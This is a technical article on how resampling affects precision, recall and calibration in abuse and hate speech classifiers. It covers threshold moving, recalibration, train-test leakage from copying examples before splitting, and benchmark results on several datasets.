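The cut-off is 3.09 without resampling and 1.25 with balanced classes. The table gives the results for four training ratios, all at a threshold of 0.5. Its last column is G-mean, which many resampling studies report. G-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the share of harmless posts left unflagged.

| Training ratio | Equivalent threshold without resampling | Abuse caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | G-mean |
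|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (no resampling) | 0.50 | 278 | 100 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 49.5 (half) | 0.33 | 378 | 245 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 629 | 1,480 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 1 (balanced) | 0.01 | 894 | 10,460 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

All four models rank the posts identically, with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. Going from no resampling to a ratio of 10 catches 351 more abusive posts but adds about 1,380 false alarms, or four for each extra catch. Going on to a ratio of 1 catches another 265 and adds almost 9,000 false alarms, or 34 for each extra catch. The number of false alarms per extra catch rises because each further step flags posts that are less likely to be abusive, and at the balanced model's cut-off only one post in a hundred is abusive.

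Much of this trade-off doesn't show up in F1, which is 0.40 both without resampling and at a ratio of 10. The model trained without resampling misses 722 abusive posts, while the one trained at a ratio of 10 misses 371 but raises fifteen times as many false alarms. Halving the original ratio, a rule of thumb in some work on abuse data, gives an F1 of about 0.47 here, slightly below the peak of about 0.48 at a ratio of 31. G-mean keeps rising until the classes are balanced, because even the 10,460 false alarms at that point are only 10.6% of the harmless posts.

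### Does resampling do more than move the threshold?

Real models don't learn probabilities perfectly, so the idealised argument needs testing. For their survey of SMOTE, Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six learning algorithms that ranged from single decision trees to gradient boosting (which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). They resampled only the training data and tested all 636 combinations of dataset and algorithm.

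| Measure | Share of combinations in which SMOTE did better | Depends on the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 61.8% | Yes |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% | No |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% | No |

SMOTE usually improved the measures that depend on the threshold, made no overall difference to ROC-AUC, and lowered PR-AUC more often than it raised it. This is close to what moving the threshold would produce. Intharah and colleagues also explain why resampling scores so well on G-mean. If both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, as in the worked example, G-mean is highest when the cut-off is midway between the two means, which is exactly where training on balanced data puts it.

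If resampling only changes the threshold, a developer can get the same benefit by setting the threshold directly. The benchmark tested this with random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, and with gradient boosting. For both, a threshold tuned on the training data without resampling beat SMOTE in G-mean by a median of about 0.04. Class weights did as well as SMOTE. Yet of the 71 empirical studies in the survey, only three compared their method with a moved threshold, and only one with plain class weights. Provost warned in 2000 that using standard classifiers on imbalanced data without adjusting the threshold "may well be a critical mistake".

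However, Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács of 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of all four algorithms tested, including from 0.812 to 0.881 for a single decision tree. Kovács didn't include strong ensembles of trees, and later studies that did found little or no gain in ranking for them. Oversampling may make up for weaknesses in simple algorithms that better ones don't have.

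All of these results come from tabular data, where each example is a row of measured features, and Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusions to such data. The same pattern appeared in their five datasets with at least 100 features, where SMOTE won 24 of 30 combinations by G-mean but only 9 by PR-AUC. None of the data was abusive text, and a hate speech classifier built on a language model differs from these models in ways that could affect the results.

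**Finite samples.** Undersampling leaves fewer examples, which makes a model's estimates noisier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that it can also make ranking easier by spreading out the low probabilities. Two posts with true chances of 0.1% and 0.2% score 0.09 and 0.17 after balancing, so a small estimation error is less likely to put them in the wrong order. They show that undersampling improves the ranking around a post with true probability p if

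β ÷ (p + β(1 − p))² > √(v_s ÷ v)

where v is the variance of the estimates without undersampling and v_s the larger variance with it. At 1% prevalence and full balancing, the left side is 82 for p = 0.001 and 2.8 for p = 0.05. Above p = 0.09 it drops below 1, so the condition cannot hold. Undersampling can therefore help to sort the unlikely posts while it blurs the order of the likely ones, and those are the posts at the head of a moderators' queue.

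In a simulation with 5% positive examples, 89% of the test points met the condition. Balancing raised the rank correlation between their estimated and true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75. But the derivation assumes that errors are the same size at every probability, and a model whose errors shrink near zero would gain less from balancing.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from intensive care, where a random forest predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million measurements, 1.8% of them low. Undersampling to equal class sizes raised the model's ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered its PR-AUC, which depends more on the cases the model scores highest, from 0.22 to 0.19.

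Balancing the classes by undersampling discards most of the hard negatives, such as non-abusive posts that quote slurs, whereas lowering the threshold keeps all the training data. The worked example assumes the two classes stay 2.5 standard deviations apart either way. But a model trained on few hard negatives may separate the classes less well, which would produce more false alarms at any given recall.

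Moving the threshold helps only if the model's scores tend to rank abusive posts above harmless ones. Elkan notes that C4.5, a widely used decision-tree program, often prunes a tree for a rare class down to a single node that assigns everything to the majority class. Every post then gets the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Resampling before training or switching off pruning can prevent this. In the experiment with 25 threats, BERT labelled every comment as a non-threat. Recall alone doesn't show whether it failed in a similar way or ranked the threats well but gave them all scores below 0.5.

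SMOTE breaks the assumption that resampling leaves each class's distribution unchanged, because its synthetic points have about two thirds of the original variance. If the abusive posts in the worked example became a normal distribution with that variance, the odds would be multiplied by 99 and then by a second factor that varies between posts: 1.2 at the centre of the abusive class and about a quarter at the centre of the harmless one. The odds would rise less for an abusive post far from the others than for a typical one.

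**Learned features.** A neural network learns which features of a text to use and how to weigh them, and the training ratio may influence both. Intharah and colleagues describe image-recognition experiments in which networks did better when they learned features from the original data and only the final classifier was then retrained on balanced data. If resampling only moved a threshold, the stage at which a developer applied it wouldn't matter. These results suggest that balancing from the start can harm the features, but they concern images, and a language model pretrained on large amounts of text has already learned most of its features before it is trained to detect abuse.

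### What happens to calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 30% of the posts scored 0.3 are abusive. Ranking measures can't detect a loss of calibration, so researchers often use the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the posts into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of posts in it that are abusive:

ECE = Σ (posts in bin ÷ all posts) × |share abusive in bin − average score in bin|

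The balanced model in the worked example gives an average score of 0.16 to a set of posts of which 1% are abusive. It overestimates the probability of abuse for every post, so its ECE is the difference between 0.16 and 0.01, which is 0.15. The Brier score is another common measure and, as with ECE, lower is better. It is the average squared difference between a post's score and its true label, which is 1 for abuse and 0 for harmless posts.

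Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how much resampling damaged calibration on five public tabular datasets, using random forests and gradient boosting. Each resampling method fully balanced the classes in the training data only. Liu repeated five-fold cross-validation with ten random seeds. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the two model types.

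| Dataset | Majority per minority example | No resampling | Copying | SMOTE | Undersampling | Class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pima | 1.9 | 0.108 | 0.117 | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.108 |
| credit-g | 2.3 | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.096 |
| phoneme | 2.4 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.079 | 0.036 |
| adult | 3.2 | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.039 |
| yeast_ml8 | 70.1 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.395 | 0.009 |

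On average, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.052 to 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with copying and 0.186 with undersampling. F1 for the minority class rose in all three cases, from 0.530 to between 0.545 and 0.555, so a developer who watched only F1 would have seen an improvement. Liu concludes that SMOTE's damage is small. But in four of the five datasets, the majority class is at most about three times the size of the minority class, so balancing multiplies the minority-class odds by no more than about 3. Balancing abuse data often requires a factor of 10, 100 or more.

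On yeast_ml8, undersampling left roughly 50 training examples, and Liu attributes most of the error to the small sample. Liu also trained a forest on a balanced random sample of the same size and got almost the same ECE, 0.397. Because both samples were balanced, this check can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the ratio. In this dataset, 1.4% of the examples are positive, so a model that learned nothing from balanced data and scored everything 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.486. The changed ratio is enough to explain an error this large, and the lack of data probably kept the model from doing better.

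Copying brought yeast_ml8 to the same ratio and hardly affected calibration, probably because a fully grown tree keeps splitting the data until each leaf, or final group, contains only one label. All the copies of a rare example land in the same leaf, which already contained only rare examples, so its share of rare examples is 100% whether it holds one copy or seventy. Elkan adds that class proportions have little influence on how a tree chooses its splits. Undersampling is different because it removes the majority examples around each rare one, and the leaves for the rare class expand into the empty space.

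Copying examples does change forests of such trees somewhat. Each tree normally trains on a random draw that contains about 63% of the examples, but an example with many copies appears in nearly every draw, so more trees vote for the rare class near it. In the benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, random forests trained on copies scored a median of 0.010 below SMOTE in G-mean, compared with 0.046 below for forests without resampling.

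The medical study by Andersen and colleagues allows a direct check of the odds argument. They used data on 605,842 patients to retrain models for ten clinical prediction tasks, both with the original class balance and after balancing the classes by copying, undersampling or SMOTE. For each model they report a calibration intercept, roughly the constant needed to correct the log-odds of its predictions on average. If balancing multiplies the odds by the class ratio, the model should overestimate the log-odds by the natural logarithm of that ratio. The next table compares this expected overestimate with the observed one for five of their models.

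| Task and model | Predicted | No resampling | Copying | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 2.08 | −0.05 | 2.08 | 2.12 | 2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 1.82 | 0.09 | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 3.18 | 0.20 | 3.27 | 3.42 | 1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 3.18 | −0.20 | 1.36 | 3.51 | 2.04 |
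| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | 3.03 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 3.16 | 0.36 |

Undersampling matches the prediction closely in every row. Copying matches it for logistic regression, the neural network and XGBoost (a gradient boosting program), but not for AutoGluon, which combines many models automatically, or the intensive care model. Those two may be flexible enough to memorise the copies, as fully grown trees do. SMOTE matches the prediction only for logistic regression. The match is not this close for every task in the study. For weekly episodes of low blood sugar, XGBoost overestimated the log-odds by about 1 after copying or undersampling, but the class ratio predicts 2.2.

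Across all tasks, the median change in ROC-AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, so resampling didn't generally improve ranking. The median Brier score got worse by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. Results varied widely between models, so a developer can't assume that copying is safe just because it did no harm to someone else's model. Copying raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.017 for the random forest that predicted low blood sugar, but from 0.027 to 0.162 for XGBoost on undiagnosed diabetes, even though that model's ROC-AUC stayed at 0.83.

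### Repairing the scores

The correction formula works only when resampling has changed nothing but the class ratio. When Liu applied the general version to gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE, average ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on the adult dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that SMOTE changes the shape of the rare class. The last two rows of the table above suggest that a flexible model trained on copies may overestimate the log-odds by only 1 instead of 3. Applying the full correction would then make it underestimate abuse.

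Recalibration avoids these assumptions by learning from data how scores relate to outcomes. The developer sets aside labelled posts in their original proportions, scores them, and fits a curve that turns each score into a probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve by logistic regression. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. It can fit many more shapes than Platt scaling, but it needs more data and gives the same probability to all posts on the same step.

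Platt scaling has a weakness that matters here. It assumes that the log-odds of abuse rise in a straight line with the score. After undersampling, the true relation for a perfect model is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ln β + ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

which is not a straight line in s. With β = 1/99, going from a score of 0.50 to 0.59 raises the true probability from 1.0% to 1.4%, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises it from 8% to 50%. No single slope fits both. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that ordinary Platt scaling therefore cannot calibrate a model that has learned the undersampled data perfectly.

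The remedy is to use the log-odds of the score as the input instead of the score. The relation is then a straight line with a slope of 1, and the fitted intercept estimates ln β. Ordinary Platt scaling can still work for a model that pulls its scores towards 0.5 in a particular S-shaped pattern. Real models seldom match either case exactly, so Phelps and colleagues recommend using the log-odds and fitting a smooth curve rather than a line.

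In Liu's experiments, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025, both lower than the 0.052 of the models without resampling. But Liu didn't recalibrate the models without resampling, so the comparison shows the value of recalibration but gives little evidence about whether SMOTE adds anything once both sets are recalibrated. After Platt scaling, the SMOTE models had a minority-class F1 of 0.511, below the 0.530 of the models without resampling. This would be expected if recalibration lowers the inflated scores while the threshold stays at 0.5, because the extra recall from SMOTE then disappears.

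Recalibration also leaves less data for training. Liu set aside 30% of the training examples for it. A developer with 100 examples of threats who did the same would train on 70 and fit the calibration curve to 30. Average ROC-AUC in Liu was 0.848 after SMOTE and Platt scaling, compared with 0.850 without either, but in a separate check the loss was 0.038. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), cited by Intharah and colleagues, recalibration could not always repair the damage from resampling.

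Averaging several undersampled models is another option. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) cites an experiment by Wallace and Dahabreh in which this lowered the Brier score for minority examples without worsening the overall score. Part of that improvement is automatic, because undersampling inflates the predicted probabilities, which moves them closer to 1 for positive examples. The steady overall score suggests that averaging also removed some noise.

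### Automatic removal and review queues

Inflated scores do the most harm when a platform treats them as probabilities. A platform might automatically remove posts that score above 0.9, expecting at least nine in ten removals to be right. In the worked example, the model without resampling would remove about 71 abusive posts and 4 harmless ones. The balanced model would remove about 645 abusive posts and 1,650 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its removals would be mistakes. A post it scores at 0.9 has only an 8% chance of being abusive. Applying the correction formula to the balanced model's scores before the rule would bring the removals back to about 71 abusive posts and 4 harmless ones.

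If human moderators read the 1,000 highest-scoring posts each day, multiplying all the odds by 99 doesn't change which posts they read or in what order. But if every post scoring above 0.5 goes into their queue, the queue grows from 378 posts to more than 11,000. At 30 seconds per post, the moderators' work increases from about 3 hours to about 95.

Resampling causes a further problem in queues that combine several classifiers, because each classifier may have its own multiplier. In the full Jigsaw data there are about 323 other comments for every threat and 19 for every insult. If a developer balances the training data for each classifier separately, a comment with a 5% chance of being a threat scores 0.94, and one with a 50% chance of being an insult scores 0.95. The two comments would appear close together in a queue sorted by highest score. A platform may well want to read possible threats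 first, but it can set that priority openly by applying a weight for each category to calibrated scores.

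## Test scores inflated by copying examples before the data are split

If resampling mostly trades missed abuse for false alarms, a sharp rise in both precision and recall after copying abusive posts is surprising. One possible cause is leakage, where test examples or copies of them get into the training data. This happens when a developer copies the abusive posts before splitting the data at random. Copies of the same post then end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier scores higher by recognising posts it has already seen.

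### The cyberbullying results of 2018

Agrawal and Awekar (2018), in *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*, trained four kinds of neural network on three datasets. One was Waseem and Hovy's 2016 collection of about 16,000 tweets, with 3,117 labelled sexist, 1,937 racist and the rest neither. The other two were 12,000 question-and-answer pairs from Formspring and more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments. Agrawal and Awekar tripled the abusive posts and used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set for a model trained on the rest.

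The table gives their results for one network, a bidirectional LSTM with attention, which processes each text in both directions and learns which words to weight most heavily.

| Category | Precision, no copying | Precision, tripled | Recall, no copying | Recall, tripled | F1, no copying | F1, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formspring, bullying | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
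| Twitter, racist | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Twitter, sexist | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Wikipedia, personal attack | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Precision and recall rose together in every row. Copying also removed most of the differences between networks. On Formspring, with randomly initialised word vectors, the simplest network had an F1 of 0.30 and the most complex had 0.44 without copying. With copying, they had 0.91 and 0.90. This would make sense if both networks were simply recognising test posts they had seen in training.

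A replication later that year didn't find the problem. Dadvar and Eckert (2018), in *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models*, followed the same experimental setup and got similar scores. They then applied it to about 54,000 YouTube comments, about 6,500 of them bullying. Before oversampling, F1 was between 0.12 and 0.35, depending on the word vectors. Tripling the bullying comments raised it to between 0.86 and 0.92. They wrote that they tripled the bullying posts in the training data, but gains this large suggest that copies reached the test data too.

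Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found the fault by reading the code. Agrawal and Awekar had also written that they replicated bullying posts "in the training data", but their program tripled those posts in the whole dataset before splitting it and training the model. Arango and colleagues ran this procedure on the 14,949 tweets they could still retrieve and reproduced the reported F1 of about 0.94. They then repeated the experiment with the same network and settings, but split the data first and tripled only the hateful tweets in the training part.

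| Class | Precision, copied first | Precision, split first | Recall, copied first | Recall, split first | F1, copied first | F1, split first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.865 | 0.934 | 0.883 |
| Racist | 0.949 | 0.696 | 0.960 | 0.813 | 0.954 | 0.750 |
| Sexist | 0.925 | 0.740 | 0.970 | 0.774 | 0.946 | 0.755 |
| Macro average | 0.942 | 0.780 | 0.949 | 0.817 | 0.945 | 0.796 |

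Macro F1 fell from 0.945 to 0.796, and the two hateful classes lost about 0.20 each. Some of this drop occurs because copying before the split also triples the hateful tweets in the test set, which raises precision on them even without leakage. If the hateful tweets in the corrected experiment's test set were counted three times, macro F1 would rise to at most about 0.83, so leaked copies account for most of the gap.

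The corrected scores also suggest that copying examples did little to improve the classifier. Without copying, Dadvar and Eckert had obtained an F1 of 0.76 to 0.78 for racist tweets and 0.72 to 0.79 for sexist ones, close to the 0.750 and 0.755 in the corrected experiment. The comparison is rough because the two teams used slightly different networks and numbers of folds. Even the corrected scores probably overstate how well the classifier would do on tweets by new users, since a few users wrote most of the hateful tweets in this dataset.

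### What a lookup table would score

Arango and colleagues illustrate the leak with a classifier that labels a test post hateful if the same post is in the training data and harmless otherwise, without analyzing its language. They assume that tripling the hateful posts has made the two classes equal in size, that 15% of the data goes into the test set, and that the only duplicates are the added copies. Every post labeled hateful is then hateful, so precision is 1.00. They put recall at 38%, which gives an F1 of 0.55 for hateful posts, 0.76 for harmless ones and 0.66 on average.

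This recall figure is wrong, and the true one is much higher. The appendix to their paper calculates the probability that a given tweet has copies on both sides of the split:

3 × 0.15 × 0.85² + 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 0.38

The sum is correct, but it isn't recall. Most of the remaining 62% of tweets have all three copies in the training data. They don't appear in the test set, so the classifier can't miss them. Recall depends only on the copies that are in the test set. Starting with 8,000 hateful tweets gives whole numbers for each case:

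| Copies in test set | Copies in training data | Tweets | Test posts | Test posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4,913 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,601 | 2,601 | 2,601 |
| 2 | 1 | 459 | 918 | 918 |
| 3 | 0 | 27 | 81 | 0 |
| Total | | 8,000 | 3,600 | 3,519 |

The 3,060 tweets in the second and third rows make up the 38%. But the classifier flags 3,519 of the 3,600 hateful test posts, a recall of 97.75%. The same figure follows from the split, because the classifier misses a hateful test post only if its other two copies are also in the test set. The probability of that is 0.15², so recall is 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775. With 3,600 harmless posts in the test set, F1 is 0.989 for both classes. The lookup alone scores near-perfectly, so the example supports Arango and colleagues' argument more strongly than they claimed.

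A lookup that flags only tweets with a copy in the training data would miss every abusive tweet it had never seen. Its recall in the ten-fold experiment would still be 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, because each test set holds 10% of the data. If it also gave each tweet the label of its training copy, its macro F1 would be about 0.99, higher than the neural network's 0.945.

With k copies of each post and a share p of the data in the test set, the recall of the lookup is

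1 − p^(k − 1)

With five folds, this is 0.80 for two copies, 0.96 for three and 0.992 for four. A developer who chooses how much to copy by comparing scores on leaky folds will therefore tend to choose too much. Agrawal and Awekar tried several replication rates and judged three to be "good enough", which is consistent with the small increase after the third copy.

### How common the mistake still is

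The SMOTE survey of November 2026 estimates that 37% of applied studies resample the whole dataset before splitting it. Intharah and colleagues started from 14,738 records of studies that applied existing resampling methods to their own problems. They drew 100 at random from each of three periods and selected 50 from each period for full reading. They could obtain 116 of these 150 papers, and 110 of those turned out to be applications.

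| Period | Records | Applications read in full | Resampled before splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | 1,198 | 29 | 11 (38%) |
| 2021 to 2023 | 2,543 | 42 | 22 (52%) |
| Since 2024 | 10,997 | 39 | 13 (33%) |

Of the 110 papers, 46 made this mistake, a raw share of 42%. Weighting each period by its number of records lowers the share to 37.0%, with a 95% interval from 25.6% to 48.4%. The survey found no trend over time. Another 41 papers stated that they resampled only the training data, and 23 didn't say whether they did. Some of those 23 probably made the mistake too, which would raise the true share.

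AI systems coded the papers, and the human authors checked a sample of the codes. The estimate is weak evidence about abuse classifiers because it covers all fields, with medicine the largest, and only 24 of the 289 applications in the wider sample concerned social or text data. The evidence that the mistake matters wherever it occurs is better. A separate search of the medical literature found eight studies that compared resampling before the split with resampling after it, and resampling first inflated the results in all eight.

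### A probable case from 2026

The hate speech study by Nge and colleagues, published in March 2026, probably has the same fault. They expanded the hateful class by adding versions of its texts altered with changes such as synonyms, typing errors and paraphrases. One of their six models was Delta TF-IDF, a word-count method that gives more weight to words that distinguish hateful texts from others.

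| Dataset | Accuracy, no augmentation | Accuracy, augmented | Macro F1, no augmentation | Macro F1, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Corpus | 0.655 | 0.675 | 0.412 | 0.675 |
| Gab and Reddit | 0.889 | 0.923 | 0.874 | 0.923 |
| Stormfront | 0.897 | 0.982 | 0.558 | 0.982 |
| Merged | 0.821 | 0.880 | 0.777 | 0.880 |

After augmentation, accuracy and macro F1 are identical to three decimal places on all four datasets, which shouldn't happen on data with the original class proportions. Only 1,196 of the 10,944 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, are hateful. On a test set with that mix, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.982 can have a macro F1 of at most 0.957, even if every error is a false alarm. Both measures can be 0.982 only if the classes in the test data are roughly equal in size.

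The description of the method suggests how this happened. Nge and colleagues state that they used augmentation "exclusively during training", but they describe ten-fold cross-validation for Delta TF-IDF within the 80% of the data reserved for training. If they augmented that 80% before dividing it into folds, every test fold would be balanced and would contain variants of sentences in the other nine folds. Balancing the Stormfront data takes about eight versions of each hateful sentence, so almost every version in a test fold would have another version of the same sentence in the training folds.

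A mislabelled column is another possibility, because micro-averaged F1 always equals accuracy. But leaked variants would explain why ROC-AUC on Stormfront rose from 0.819 to 0.997, and a mislabelled column would not. Balanced test data would not explain the rise either, since ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the class mix.

The five transformer models, for which the study describes separate validation and test sets, showed no such jump. On Stormfront, augmentation lowered macro F1 for all five. For gpt-oss-20b, which had the best baseline scores, it fell from 0.815 to 0.753. Nge and colleagues conclude that older methods benefit greatly from augmentation while transformers may not. Leakage is a simpler explanation for the contrast, but this is an inference from the published tables and the described procedure.

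### Why near-duplicates and paraphrases leak too

An altered copy can inflate test scores almost as much as an exact one. If "you will regret this" is in the training data and "you'll regret this" is in the test set, a classifier can label the second correctly by remembering only the word "regret". SMOTE causes a similar leak through feature vectors. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes how applying it before the split puts close neighbours on opposite sides of the split. With 98 synthetic points per threat and a fifth of the data in the test set, each real threat in the test set has about 78 of the synthetic points generated from it in the training data.

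When posts are augmented before the split, an altered post can land in the test set while its original is in the training data, or the reverse. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) shows both cases in a dataset that included augmented posts. In a random split, 13,164 test records shared an origin with something in the training data. Of these, 11,219 were altered versions of training posts, and the other 1,945 were original posts whose altered versions were in the training data. Removing synthetic posts from the test set would have left those 1,945 originals in place. One class, suicidal ideation, had no augmented posts and was unaffected.

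Searching for similar texts after the split doesn't reliably catch altered copies. The mental-health study flagged pairs with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. If a program replaces two words in a post of ten different words, the two versions share 8 of 12 words, a similarity of only 0.67. A thorough paraphrase may share almost no words with the original. A developer who generates variants should therefore record which post each one came from.

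Duplicates also occur without oversampling. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) reports 2,017 duplicated tweets in the dataset by Founta and colleagues, probably because annotators had labelled both originals and retweets. Their effect on scores varies. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of purchase descriptions, found that identical texts in both the training and test sets inflated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points in models based on the words of the text. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) found that duplicates in tabular data raised ROC-AUC by up to 4.8 points, and notes that scores close to perfect have little room to rise.

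### The correct order of steps

To prevent leakage, a developer has to split the data before resampling and keep related posts together:

1. Group exact duplicates, retweets and known paraphrases of the same post.
2. Assign each whole group to the training, validation or test data, and leave the validation and test data in their original proportions.
3. Copy, delete or generate examples in the training data only. Under cross-validation, repeat this separately for each round, using only the folds that train the model in that round.
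4. Choose the training ratio and the decision threshold on the validation data, then score the test data once.

*Not Safe for All* (2026), which tests safety filters for image generators, uses this grouping. Its dataset contains prompts that each have five paraphrases in different dialects, and each prompt stays on the same side of the split as its paraphrases. The researchers then checked for overlap and found no exact duplicates across the split.

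The data should also be split before any step that learns from them, including choosing the vocabulary and training word embeddings. Arango and colleagues found such a leak in a 2017 hate speech classifier by Badjatiya and colleagues, which used labelled tweets from the test set to learn its word embeddings. When Arango and colleagues learned the embeddings from the training set alone, macro F1 fell from 0.931 to 0.731, a larger drop than the one from correcting early copying.

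Class weights create no copies, so they can't leak posts across the split. Undersampling before the split doesn't leak posts either, but it leaves too few harmless posts in the test set, which overstates precision.

For an existing dataset, *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) describes a direct test, which is to remove every training post that exactly or nearly matches a test post, retrain the model, and score it on the unchanged test set. A clear fall in the score suggests that the model was relying on the matches, though losing training examples can also lower it a little. The lookup classifier needs no training, so it is a quicker way to check for exact copies. After a clean split, it finds no matches and has zero recall.

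## Measured effects on precision and recall in abuse classifiers

Experiments that keep copied posts out of the test data report much smaller gains than those that don't. On datasets with hundreds or thousands of abusive examples, resampling the training data for a pretrained model usually changes F1 by a point or two, in either direction. Precision and recall often change much more, but many papers don't report them separately.

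### One BERT model on eight datasets

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, fine-tuning the same English BERT model on eight datasets. They tuned the training ratio for each dataset on validation data and trained every version with three random seeds. They report only F1, so a gain could mean more abuse caught or fewer false alarms. Average macro F1 was 74.0 without resampling, 74.6 with random oversampling and 74.2 with random undersampling. In the table, ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

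| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Macro F1, no resampling | Change with oversampling | Change with undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta tweets | 46,452 | 4 | 62.7 ± 0.9 | +1.28 | +1.68 |
| Twitter hate speech | 31,962 | 2 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | +0.44 | −0.05 |
| Davidson tweets | 24,783 | 3 | 74.7 ± 0.6 | +0.94 | +1.87 |
| Sexist tweets | 13,631 | 2 | 84.4 ± 0.5 | +0.47 | −0.03 |
| Stormfront sentences | 10,703 | 2 | 76.9 ± 0.7 | +0.36 | −1.17 |
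| Civil Comments (sample) | 5,000 | 2 | 76.0 ± 0.5 | −0.14 | −2.02 |
| US election tweets | 3,000 | 2 | 75.6 ± 1.5 | +0.61 | +1.38 |
| Kinds of misogyny | 2,245 | 5 | 54.7 ± 2.4 | +1.05 | −0.19 |

Oversampling raised the score on seven of the eight datasets and undersampling on three. Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from random variation between seeds. With three runs per condition, the standard error of the change from oversampling ranges from 0.4 to 1.7 points across datasets, and only the gains on the Founta and Davidson tweets exceed twice their standard error. If oversampling had no effect, seven or more of the eight scores would rise about 3.5% of the time. Oversampling therefore probably has a small benefit, but the average gain of 0.6 points has a standard error of about 0.35.

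Results also vary by chance with the choice of test comments, not only with the random seed. The Civil Comments sample leaves about 1,000 comments for testing, of which roughly 80 are toxic, so one more missed toxic comment lowers recall by over a percentage point. Repeating the training on the same split doesn't reveal this variation.

In the paper's per-class results for the Davidson tweets, oversampling raised F1 from 40.5 to 43.6 for hate speech, lowered it from 94.5 to 94.0 for offensive language, and left it almost unchanged for the remaining tweets. Nearly all of the gain in macro F1 came from hate speech, the rare class that oversampling was meant to help.

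More elaborate methods did no better than copying examples. Replacing random words with HateBERT's suggestions gave an average score of 73.9, and swapping terms from a lexicon of abusive words gave 74.2. Focal loss, which does not change the data, averaged 74.5. It raised scores on seven datasets and lowered them only on the election tweets, by 1.2 points.

### Does the size of the dataset decide the method?

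Zhang and colleagues recommend oversampling for two-class datasets and small multiclass datasets, and undersampling for large multiclass datasets. The advice on undersampling is plausible because a large dataset can lose many majority examples and still have enough left. At the best ratio for the Davidson tweets, undersampling deletes about 63% of the offensive tweets but leaves more than 4,000 for training.

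The advice about undersampling is based on only two datasets, Founta and Davidson. The Twitter hate speech set is larger than Davidson's and gained nothing from undersampling, while the election tweets, with only 3,000 texts, gained 1.4 points. The number of classes could matter more than the number of texts, but eight datasets are too few to separate their effects.

Further runs on Civil Comments show how unstable such conclusions are.

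| Civil Comments sample | Ratio | No resampling | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.5 | 76.0 ± 0.5 | 75.9 ± 2.6 | 74.0 ± 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 79.0 ± 2.2 | 80.3 ± 0.8 | 81.5 ± 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 11.5 | 79.2 ± 1.2 | 79.1 ± 1.6 | 78.7 ± 1.7 |
| 40,000 | 11.5 | 79.2 ± 0.6 | 79.7 ± 0.9 | 79.2 ± 0.4 |

Undersampling lowered F1 by 2.0 points on one sample of 5,000 comments and raised it by 2.5 on another from the same source, although the second sample was less imbalanced. With 40,000 comments, the three conditions were within half a point of each other, so a developer with that much data could skip resampling and lose almost nothing in F1.

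### Starting at half the original ratio

Full balance was never the best setting for oversampling or undersampling in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting at half the original ratio and tuning from there, with a slightly higher ratio for datasets of at least 10,000 texts and a lower one for smaller datasets. For a dataset with 12 harmless posts per abusive one, that means starting at 6 to 1.

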